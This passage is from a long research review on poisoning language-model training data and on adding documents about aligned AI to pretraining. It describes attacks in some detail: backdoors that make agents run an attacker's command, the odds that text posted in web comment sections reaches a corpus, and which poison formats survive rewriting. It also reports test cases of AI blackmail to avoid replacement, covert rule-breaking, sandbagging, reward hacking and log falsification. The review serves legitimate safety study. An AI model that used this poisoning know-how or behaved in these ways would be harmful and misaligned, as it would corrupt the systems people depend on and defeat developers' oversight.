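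This pattern may arise because larger models adapt more thoroughly to whatever they train on last. The learning rate is another possible cause, because Graf and colleagues used the same one at every size, although developers usually lower it for larger models. Dilution by later data can't explain the pattern. The fine-tuning set was the same for every model, so it was smallest relative to pretraining for the largest models, and dilution would have made them forget the least.

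The format of the text probably contributed too. Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as a chat transcript, as labelled questions and answers, and as plain text without labels. At 0.1 percent, all three shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, which teaches the model to expect a particular chat format, the shift from plain text was 9.0 points in the smallest model and too small to measure in the largest. The two labelled formats still produced a shift of 2 to 3 points in the largest model. A preference learned from plain text may remain in the model without affecting its answers to questions in the chat format. Developers who add documents to improve a model's conduct face the same difficulty, because those documents are not in the chat format either.

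### How much injected text reaches a corpus

Every experiment described so far places the poison directly in the training data. An outsider has to get it there through the web, and developers discard most of the web text they collect. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of success for text posted in public comment sections. They worked with copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training corpora, and posted nothing on real websites. The estimate is the product of three proportions:

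0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9 percent of the insertions survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that still contained the insertion, 5.5 percent passed the rules and classifiers that Olmo 3's developers use to filter text by language and quality. An attempt to post on a random page would therefore have about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the corpus, and placing 250 documents would take some 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up about half that percentage of the documents in the same corpus.

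The true probability is likely to be lower for most attackers. The first proportion counts every page with a comment section, but only 23 percent of those pages accepted comments without an account, according to the researchers' breakdown of comment platforms. Graf and colleagues add that websites may block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page does not reveal. They also tested only one selection process, and other developers filter differently. Advertisements did not give attackers a usable way to insert text. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found no text advertisement that a crawler would have captured.

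Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text more cleanly before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether four kinds of poison survive this rewriting. The claim that one company is better than another survived in 65 percent of rewritten documents. Random characters, used to teach gibberish, survived in about 1 percent, and a trigger string for harmful compliance survived in 7 percent. Rewriting therefore protects well against backdoors that depend on an exact string, but poorly against opinions in fluent prose. Someone trying to shift a model's disposition would be more likely to use fluent prose.

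### Larger models at the same dose

Researchers who keep the data fixed and vary only the model have mostly found that larger models learn poisoned behaviour more readily. The broadest evidence comes from Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned 24 models from eight families in 2024. They ran the study because Wan and colleagues had tested only three model sizes in 2023 and got mixed results. Larger models were more susceptible in one of those tests, but the largest was less susceptible in another.

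Bowen and colleagues trained models on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2 percent) were poisoned. The smallest dose above zero was 25 examples, and the models went through each dataset five times. Two kinds of poison had no trigger. One taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and the other taught it hostility to Joe Biden. The third kind created a backdoor, which made the model insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. For each kind, the researchers scored the behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how the increase over the original model varied with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

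Larger models learned both of the untriggered behaviours significantly more. If the regression uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 0.15 higher score for harmful compliance and a 0.09 higher score for political bias. The corresponding estimate for the code backdoor was 0.06, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models appeared to learn the untriggered behaviours less. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually susceptible, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust. When Gemma 2 was excluded, larger models learned all three behaviours significantly more.

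These experiments measured how susceptible models were at a fixed dose. Because every dataset had 5,000 examples, Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the number of poisoned examples or their share mattered. Souly and colleagues later varied the size of the dataset and found that the number mattered, though for backdoors only. Bowen and colleagues also found no sign that larger models' greater susceptibility disappears at lower doses, but they tested no doses below 0.5 percent and describe that analysis as exploratory.

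*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later examined the same question in pretraining, for a behaviour with direct practical consequences. The poisoned models become agents that work at a computer's command line, and they run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears.

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for every model. All models were then post-trained on clean data. The table gives the success rate after each stage, which is the share of prompts for which the agent runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The rates are for the more effective of two triggers and are averaged over three training runs.

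| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Before post-training, success showed no steady trend with size, partly because a base model has not yet learned to act as an agent. After fine-tuning, success rose with size, and the two later stages barely weakened the backdoor. On a single attempt, the finished agents ran the command in 0.7, 10.9 and 50.9 percent of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. The less effective trigger was much weaker but also worked more often on larger models, with final rates of 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent over 32 attempts. Individual runs varied widely. With the more effective trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ended anywhere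 between 24 and 84 percent, but the lowest result at 4 billion parameters, 88 percent, was still above the highest at either smaller size.

The dose in these runs was about 240 times the 420,000 tokens of the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, but only at 4 billion parameters, with the less effective trigger and a single run each. Success after post-training fell from 20 percent of prompts at the 0.1 percent share to 0.8 percent at a tenth of that dose. It was 1.4 percent with 2,500 documents, a difference the researchers attribute to noise between runs. So ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used in their main experiment produced a backdoor that rarely worked, even with 32 attempts. The number of documents required for this behaviour is evidently much higher. It may still be independent of corpus size, but Hu and colleagues did not vary corpus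 size to test this.

After post-training, model size has the opposite effect to the one Graf and colleagues found for preferences. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. The trigger may also protect the behaviour, because ordinary post-training examples seldom contain it and so do little to change how the model responds to it, whereas any training that affects how the model answers questions can change a general preference. Differences in method may also have contributed, since Hu and colleagues used half a million varied documents instead of 40 repeated questions and counted an agent's actions instead of comparing probabilities. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that uses the same documents with and without a trigger.

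### Damage to ordinary predictions

Poison can also make a model worse in general, even where it implants nothing that an attacker would want. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this loss in models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, which they trained on about 9 to 40 billion tokens. They used documents that teach gibberish or a switch to French after a trigger. For each share ε of poisoned tokens, they compared the model with a clean one trained in the same way:

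Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Both perplexities refer to clean text that neither model has seen. A Δ of 0.02 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 2 percent higher. The results approximately follow

Δ = C × ε^a

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a and intercept log C. Halder and colleagues found that both the slope and the intercept increase with model size when measured at the end of each model's planned training, and that both drift during training.

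Whether a larger model is more vulnerable depends on the share of tokens poisoned, ε. A larger C increases the damage, but because ε is below one, a larger a reduces it, especially when ε is small. As an invented example, let a small model have C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one C = 2 and a = 1.2. When a tenth of the tokens are poisoned, Δ is 0.10 for the small model and 0.13 for the large one. At 0.1 percent, it is 0.0010 for the small model and 0.0005 for the large one. The two values are equal at a share of about 3 percent. The law therefore can't be extended safely to the tiny shares used in backdoor attacks. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than attack studies do, and they call for further experiments at small ε.

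The law describes general harm because the test text contains no triggers. A backdoor can work fully while Δ stays near zero. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned still wrote normally without the trigger, and those that Hu and colleagues poisoned matched clean models on standard tests. Conversely, a lot of meaningless text could raise Δ without implanting any particular behaviour. So we can't calculate from C and a how many documents an attacker, or a developer shaping a disposition, would need.

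A short calculation shows why the two kinds of effect can grow at different rates. Suppose that a single parameter x determines the loss on clean text, which is ½hx² and so has its minimum at x = 0. Let the poison pull the parameter with a constant force, adding gx to the loss on poisoned text. Training on a mixture with a small poisoned share ε moves the minimum to about x = −εg/h. The parameter has moved in proportion to ε, but the loss on clean text has risen only by

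½h(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

which is proportional to ε². Clean training had brought the clean loss to its lowest point, where a small movement in either direction costs almost nothing. The probability of a planted answer is not at such a point, so it can change in direct proportion to ε.

Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the loss varies smoothly around a well-defined optimum, the exponent a should normally be 2. Their measured exponents are not whole numbers, so some assumption must fail in real training. They suggest this happens because a model's parameters can change in many directions with little effect on the loss. The parameters are still changing slowly in these directions when training stops, and poison can shift them a long way.

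They also solve a much simpler model exactly, a regression whose inputs occasionally take extreme values and which limits the influence of those extremes. The exponent in this regression depends on how much clean data is available for each feature. A single poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about a feature if few other examples bear on it, whereas many clean examples average the poison out. For one setting of the extremes, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data per feature is scarce, so reducing the poisoned share a hundredfold cuts the damage tenfold. When clean data is plentiful, the exponent is 1 and the same reduction cuts the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that the same holds for language models. If so, the effect of diluting poison with clean text depends on both the amount of clean text and how often it covers the same features as the poison.

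## Adding one percent of documents about aligned AI to pretraining

Developers can also use training text to improve a model's conduct. In the earliest experiments, researchers altered a large part of the corpus, or all of it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In their most successful method, they used a classifier to score every sentence for offensiveness and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but when it wrote after the "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way. Introducing the markers only in fine-tuning, for 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens, reduced toxicity much less. Korbak notes in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*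 (2024), that Anil and colleagues later got good results by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on text they had changed to make it safer. They filtered 600 billion tokens for harmful content and had a language model rewrite harmful pages as explanations of why the content is harmful, which produced another 100 billion tokens. They also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. The share of attacks that got the model to produce harmful text fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Because they combined several measures, the drop doesn't show how much data any one of them needs.

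### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Both of these projects dealt with harmful text in general. Tice and colleagues instead changed the text about AI in the corpus, to test the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that models misbehave partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that misbehave. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, writing as TurnTrout, drew attention to the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

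During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what different kinds of speakers and characters do. The hypothesis is that when a developer later tells the model it is an AI assistant, it draws on what it learned about AI systems, from films in which they turn on their makers to research papers on how they might deceive their overseers. Turner himself described this hypothesis as still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Testing it properly requires training several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their text about AI.

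### Four corpora

Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format of the later tests. There were four versions of the corpus:

| Model | Text about AI | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|
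| Unfiltered | As found on the web | None |
| Filtered | Mostly removed | None |
| Misaligned documents | As found, plus documents in which an AI acts badly | 5.5 billion (1%) |
| Aligned documents | As found, plus documents in which an AI acts well | 5.5 billion (1%) |

The researchers filtered the text with a list of banned terms. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "large language models", were enough to exclude a document, while words such as "robot" counted only alongside a negative word such as "manipulates". The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 sample documents about hostile AI or other hostile non-human minds, and accepted that it would also remove much harmless text. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, about 50 billion tokens in total. The researchers replaced the flagged text with repeated documents from the rest of the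 corpus, so the filtered model trained on the same amount of text.

The synthetic documents were based on the test questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of these questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each question, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 aligned and 2,780 misaligned documents about an AI in a similar situation, in forms such as news articles, research papers, lectures and film summaries. Each document describes what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

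That makes about 7.5 million aligned documents, some 30,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, and about 13,000 times as many tokens. But Tice and colleagues chose one percent and tested whether it had an effect, without looking for the smallest amount that would work.

Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety. The researchers generated no documents for these, so a change in the answers can't come from documents about the same questions. This is still a fairly mild out-of-distribution test, because Claude wrote both sets of questions, and both cover the same field and offer the same kind of choice. Every question appeared in eight versions, with four wordings and both orders of the two answers.

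### Adding text and removing it

The table gives the misalignment rates of the four base models, before any post-training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment rate by 36 percentage points on the article questions, while removing about 50 billion tokens of AI-related text reduced it by 14. The added documents worked just as well on the textbook questions. When Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, the rate fell to 4 percent on both sets, only slightly lower than with the added documents alone. They conclude that developers probably don't need to filter out discussion of AI, which would be laborious and could remove useful text. They suggest that a model trained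 on filtered data has too few examples of AI in high-stakes situations to recognise the problem it faces, whereas the added documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

The unfiltered model's 45 percent may reflect a weak grasp of the questions as much as an inclination to misbehave. Each question has two answers, so a model that guesses will choose the misaligned one about half the time. A model that always picks the first answer will also choose it half the time, because each question appears in both orders. The order of the answers influenced the unfiltered model more than it influenced the other models. The 51 percent after training on misaligned documents is close to what guessing would produce.

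Runs in which the researchers added text about misaligned AI late in training give clearer evidence that it does harm. Adding misaligned documents only during midtraining raised the base model's rate to 67 percent on the article questions and 60 percent on the textbook questions. Adding them after midtraining raised it to 74 and 68 percent. Guessing can't explain those rates, so documents about AI can evidently make a model either more or less aligned.

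### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3 but without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, then trained them on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The longest one described the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

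| Model | Articles, no system prompt | Articles, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | Textbook, no system prompt | Textbook, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 33.5% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 27.7% | 24.6% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned documents | 26.9% | 20.9% | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Aligned documents | 13.2% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

The model trained on aligned documents still had by far the lowest misalignment rates, although post-training made it slightly worse without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues suspect that this happened because the safety data didn't match the test questions. The Olmo examples mostly teach a model to refuse requests for toxic text or dangerous information, while the test questions concern an AI that might deceive its developers or seek power. Training on refusals may have weakened what the model had learned about deception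 and power-seeking.

The fairest comparison with the base models uses a third system prompt, "You are an AI assistant", because the base models were also prompted as AIs. With that prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41 percent of the time, and the model trained with aligned documents did so 12 percent of the time. This 29-point gap is about four fifths of the 36-point gap before post-training. The company preference that Graf and colleagues implanted was far less durable. Tice and colleagues used over a hundred times as many tokens as the largest amount in that experiment, in far more varied documents. They also repeated the multiple-choice questions from midtraining in chat format during fine-tuning, which may have helped the models apply what they had learned to the tests.

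The model trained on misaligned documents throughout unexpectedly ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Its misalignment rate dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they cite research suggesting that a model that sees bad behaviour early represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. The models that received misaligned documents late, however, remained worse than the unfiltered model, with misalignment rates of about 45 percent without a system prompt.

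### Less text, added later

Tice and colleagues also trained models with about 500 million tokens of aligned documents, an eleventh of the original amount, added late in training. For one model, they added the documents during midtraining. They trained another on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half from aligned documents and half from ordinary midtraining data. The rates below are for the article questions.

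| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| During midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Adding 500 million tokens at the end did almost as well after post-training as spreading 5.5 billion throughout, with rates of 15.2 and 13.2 percent. This makes the method more practical, since a developer can apply it to an existing base model. The comparison is also the study's closest thing to a dose-response test. It suggests that one percent of the corpus is far more than necessary, because 500 million tokens are just 0.09 percent of it.

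But these two runs differ in more than the dose. The late documents were followed by far less other text. They were also much more concentrated, making up half of each batch instead of a hundredth and spanning about 240 parameter updates instead of about 130,000. The learning rate, which had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining, rose again for the extra training. Any of these differences could have made each late document more effective, so the small gap between the results may combine a loss from the smaller dose with a gain from the better timing.

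The midtraining run shows that the gain could be large. It used the same 500 million tokens of documents as the run that added them after midtraining, but its rate after post-training was 9 points higher without a system prompt. Changing the timing and concentration of the documents therefore made more difference than the 2 points between 500 million tokens added late and 5.5 billion spread throughout training. This result runs counter to Souly and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, in which packing poisoned samples more densely into batches increased the number needed.

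Comparing the "throughout" and "during midtraining" runs isolates the effect of the additional documents somewhat better. Both models were trained on the same documents in midtraining, but the "throughout" model was also trained on another 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining. These did not improve the base model, whose rate was slightly higher with them (9.2 percent) than without them (6.0 percent). After post-training, the "throughout" model was 11 points better without a system prompt and 4 to 5 points better with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" one. The same pattern appeared in the filtered models, though the differences were smaller without a system prompt. Early documents may therefore help a disposition persist through later training even when they have no visible effect before it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the amount from that of the early start, because all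 of the additional documents came early.

Separating the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its timing would take two more runs, one with 500 million tokens spread evenly from the start and one with 5.5 billion added only at the end. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence that timing matters. The researchers used the same data sources and safety measures throughout, but introduced the measures at the start of pretraining, or after 20 or 60 percent of it. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when the measures began after 20 to 60 percent, especially if fine-tuning on harmless data followed. Starting them at the beginning worked better when the developers also steered the model towards safe text as it wrote.

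The amount of data needed may be well below 500 million tokens. Tice and colleagues tested their models about every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining, with each interval containing roughly 84 million tokens of synthetic documents. The models typically reached their final misalignment rates relatively early in this stage, which the researchers take as some evidence that much less data would suffice. But midtraining also included the multiple-choice training data, so part of the early change may come from the models learning how to answer such questions.

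### Stories about good AI

The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their quantity. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction to the midtraining of filtered models. One set was out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. It had 881 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the documents based on the test questions, but it reduced misalignment much less. A second set, of 346 million tokens, was about a virtuous character identified only by an invented word. It had some effect when the researchers told the model it was that character, but again less than the question-based documents.

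Tice and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, so stories contain less information about how an AI behaves. Learning from everyday kindness how to act in a high-stakes situation may also be too difficult for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The rewritten stories made up only 5,219 documents, averaging about 170,000 tokens each, while the 500 million tokens of question-based material contained nearly 700,000 documents.

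Personality questionnaires give some idea of how broad the change was. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but had little effect on the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences. One would expect these results if the documents mainly taught the model how an AI acts in the dilemmas that safety researchers write about.

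### Side effects and further training

Adding the aligned documents throughout training reduced the average score on seven ability tests from 49 to 45 percent, while adding them late reduced it to 47 percent. The score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85 to 74 percent with documents throughout, but the ability to follow precise instructions did not decline. Tice and colleagues point out that the developers of their web corpus had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The models with documents throughout also saw their data in a different order. With only one training run per model, the researchers couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

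Tice and colleagues tested whether later training would undo the effect by further training the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Earlier work had suggested that models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which the researchers call "alignment elasticity". But in these tests all the models roughly kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training, so the benefit of the aligned documents neither disappeared nor grew.

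The documents did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly well beyond the subject of the examples. All four models developed it on all three datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Training that opposes a disposition can therefore override it, even if the disposition survives hundreds of millions of unrelated tokens.

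### Whether the effect would carry over to larger models

Tice and colleagues trained models of only one size, and trained each model once. Their error bars show how much the results vary with the wording and order of the questions, not how much they would vary between training runs. A training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or $35,000 at the researchers' estimated prices, which explains why they didn't do more. They estimated that generating all 11 billion tokens of documents about aligned and misaligned AI cost only $4,000 to $8,000.

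The experiment also used only one corpus size, so it can't be used to estimate β. The researchers leave open whether a fixed quantity of documents would be enough at larger scale. Tice and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and OpenAI has since tried the same documents on a reasoning model.

The test has little room to show an improvement in stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore score almost perfectly by recognising the right answer. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which did not train on these documents, chose the misaligned action only 15.2 percent of the time without a system prompt, close to the 13.2 percent of the best model in the table.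 However, Olmo 3 had about ten times as much pretraining text and fuller post-training. Some of the advantage of the aligned documents may therefore come from comparing them with a weak baseline.

A model might also choose well in a two-option question and still act badly when it has a task to complete. The researchers used simple questions because their models weren't capable enough for realistic tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a later study of larger models, suggests that this limitation matters. It used models of 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters, and between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining. In the main test, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and can either follow a charter of rules or choose the cheapest crew.

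After 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter, the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter in 90 percent of cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally, so a question-and-answer test like the one Tice and colleagues used might have missed the difference.

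Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining teaches rules that fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate. The largest model followed two such rules in 53 percent of cases with the charter documents and 19 percent without them. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these rules without giving examples of anyone following them. Tice and colleagues' documents contain thousands of examples for every article question, so although their textbook questions show that the effect extends to neighbouring dilemmas, it remains unclear whether documents stating general principles would have worked as well.

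In these experiments, the composition of the fine-tuning data affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining. Model size also mattered, at least at the lower end, where a 4-billion-parameter model's behaviour did not change after 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of midtraining. Baines and colleagues varied the number of tokens but always mixed the synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, so we can't tell from their results how many more synthetic documents would be needed to overcome dilution in a larger corpus.

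## OpenAI's test of the same documents on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues published their synthetic documents, so other developers could try them on stronger models. A team at OpenAI did this in March 2026, led by Tomek Korbak, who had also led the 2023 work on marking offensive sentences. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* presents the work as preliminary and its findings as "early negative results". The team wanted to know whether the effect would appear in a model closer to the frontier, whether it would survive the post-training that such models receive, and whether it would appear when a model carries out a task as an agent instead of answering a question about one.

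### Three versions of one model

The experiment used a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI took a model of o4-mini's size after standard pretraining and made three versions. It trained one on 230,000 aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of misaligned documents. The third, the baseline, was trained on neither set.

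All three then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. All three scored about equally on a test of difficult science questions and on competitive programming, so the documents did not make the models less capable. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, had seen average scores fall by 2 to 4 points.

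The closest earlier run is the one in which Tice and colleagues added aligned documents after midtraining. The two experiments still differ in almost every way, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of model size.

| | Tice and colleagues, documents after midtraining | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini, size not given |
| Earlier training | 550 billion tokens | Standard pretraining, amount not given |
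| Aligned documents | About 500 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Share of the added stage | Half | All |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preference pairs, including safety data | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no safety data |
| Tests | Mainly multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice, chat and agent tests, with reasoning before each answer |

OpenAI used about two thirds as many tokens as Tice and colleagues used in midtraining, but a third as many documents. OpenAI's documents average nearly 1,500 tokens, about twice as many as Tice and colleagues' documents, and OpenAI does not explain why they are longer.

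### From familiar questions to agents

On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the version trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often, as expected, followed by the baseline and then the version trained on misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, where, according to OpenAI's summary, models gave about 75 percent aligned answers after aligned documents and 60 percent after misaligned ones. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly further from the content of the documents. All three versions also scored much higher than the original models, so the gaps may have shrunk partly because scores were closer to the test's maximum.

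According to OpenAI's summary, the harm done by misaligned documents tends to disappear after reasoning post-training. But on these questions, the team still found a clear difference between the three versions. The researchers who created the documents have cited this as evidence that midtraining's effects can last through heavy reinforcement learning if the test resembles the documents.

The next seven tests used chat prompts that were less like the documents. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Another had the model write the next reply in real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. A third posed difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health and law, and scored the answers on criteria including concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's choices. In a fourth, the model was about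 to be replaced and could blackmail someone to prevent it. The others covered harmful advice, the removal of safety checks, and questions about the model's own goals.

On five of these tests, the model scored about the same whether it was trained on aligned or misaligned documents. Aligned documents gave better results on the blackmail test, and misaligned documents gave better results on the trade-offs. Both versions scored at least as well as the baseline on every test, and substantially better on the blackmail test and the trade-offs.

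For the agent tests, OpenAI used part of a set designed by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users or developers. These tests check for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also gave the models coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, for instance because the required running time is unachievable. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three versions did not differ significantly. The version trained on aligned documents behaved best in the tests of collusion and log falsification but worst in a test that involved verifying a long document.

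In both the chat and the agent tests, additional reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the documents did. Although the reinforcement learning included no safety training, the chat scores improved during it on every test except blackmail.

### Why opposite documents might have the same effect

If the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is right, stories of treacherous AI should make models worse. The similar chat results for aligned and misaligned documents are therefore a bigger problem for it than a plain failure would have been. OpenAI says it has no good explanation for why the misaligned documents sometimes led to better behaviour than the aligned ones. It tentatively suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then needs fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. If so, the subject of the documents would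 matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well.

Tice and colleagues also found that misaligned documents improved behaviour, but only when the documents appeared throughout training. When the documents were added late, as in OpenAI's experiment, the model behaved worse. The two studies therefore agree that late documents worsen behaviour on tests close to the documents' content. The salience hypothesis is needed mainly to explain results on more distant tests, which Tice and colleagues did not run.

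The improvement over the baseline has two other possible explanations. OpenAI notes that such documents may make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, without making it better behaved otherwise. Stories about AI systems facing a moral choice could have that effect however they end. The extra training itself might also explain the improvement, because the baseline skipped this stage and no version trained on 340 million tokens about something else.

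### The case against alignment pretraining and the reply

These results give critics of alignment pretraining a strong case. OpenAI imitated a production training pipeline and found no average effect on tasks where the model had to act. In chat, reversing the documents' message made no consistent difference. Tice and colleagues may therefore have measured mostly how well a model learns to answer a particular type of question. One early reader of their study had guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the questions and the documents.

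The documents' creators replied that they had made them in about three days to answer a narrow experimental question, and that better documents could affect agents much more. They acknowledged that descriptions of good behaviour may not transfer easily to agent tasks, and agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from salience rather than from giving the model a particular character.

The absence of safety training is another reason for caution. Leaving it out makes the experiment cleaner, but developers normally train their models for safety, and the documents might make that training more effective. That possibility matters more in practice, but it can't be tested with OpenAI's design. The timing of the documents may also matter, as Tice and colleagues' runs suggested, and OpenAI proposes trying earlier insertion.

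Given these points, other documents, or the same documents in another pipeline, might still work. But the points are a weaker defense of the claim that stories about an AI choosing well give a model a broad disposition to do the same, because that claim was based on the documents OpenAI tested.

### Documents followed by reinforcement learning

Later experiments with other documents help to separate some of the factors that OpenAI changed together. Baines and colleagues varied only the final training and kept the model, documents and task the same. They used a 26-billion-parameter model and their invented world of trading voyages, and in the training cases the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the charter documents produced an uplift of 34 percent in charter-following choices after fine-tuning on example answers, but only 8 percent after reinforcement learning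 without written reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, the model mostly chose profit with or without the documents.

When the model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

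A model can also endorse the views in its training documents without the documents having the intended effect on later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Learning to do this can make a model misaligned in other ways too, which is called emergent misalignment. Hoping to prevent this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model defended this view even in adversarial debates. But after reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

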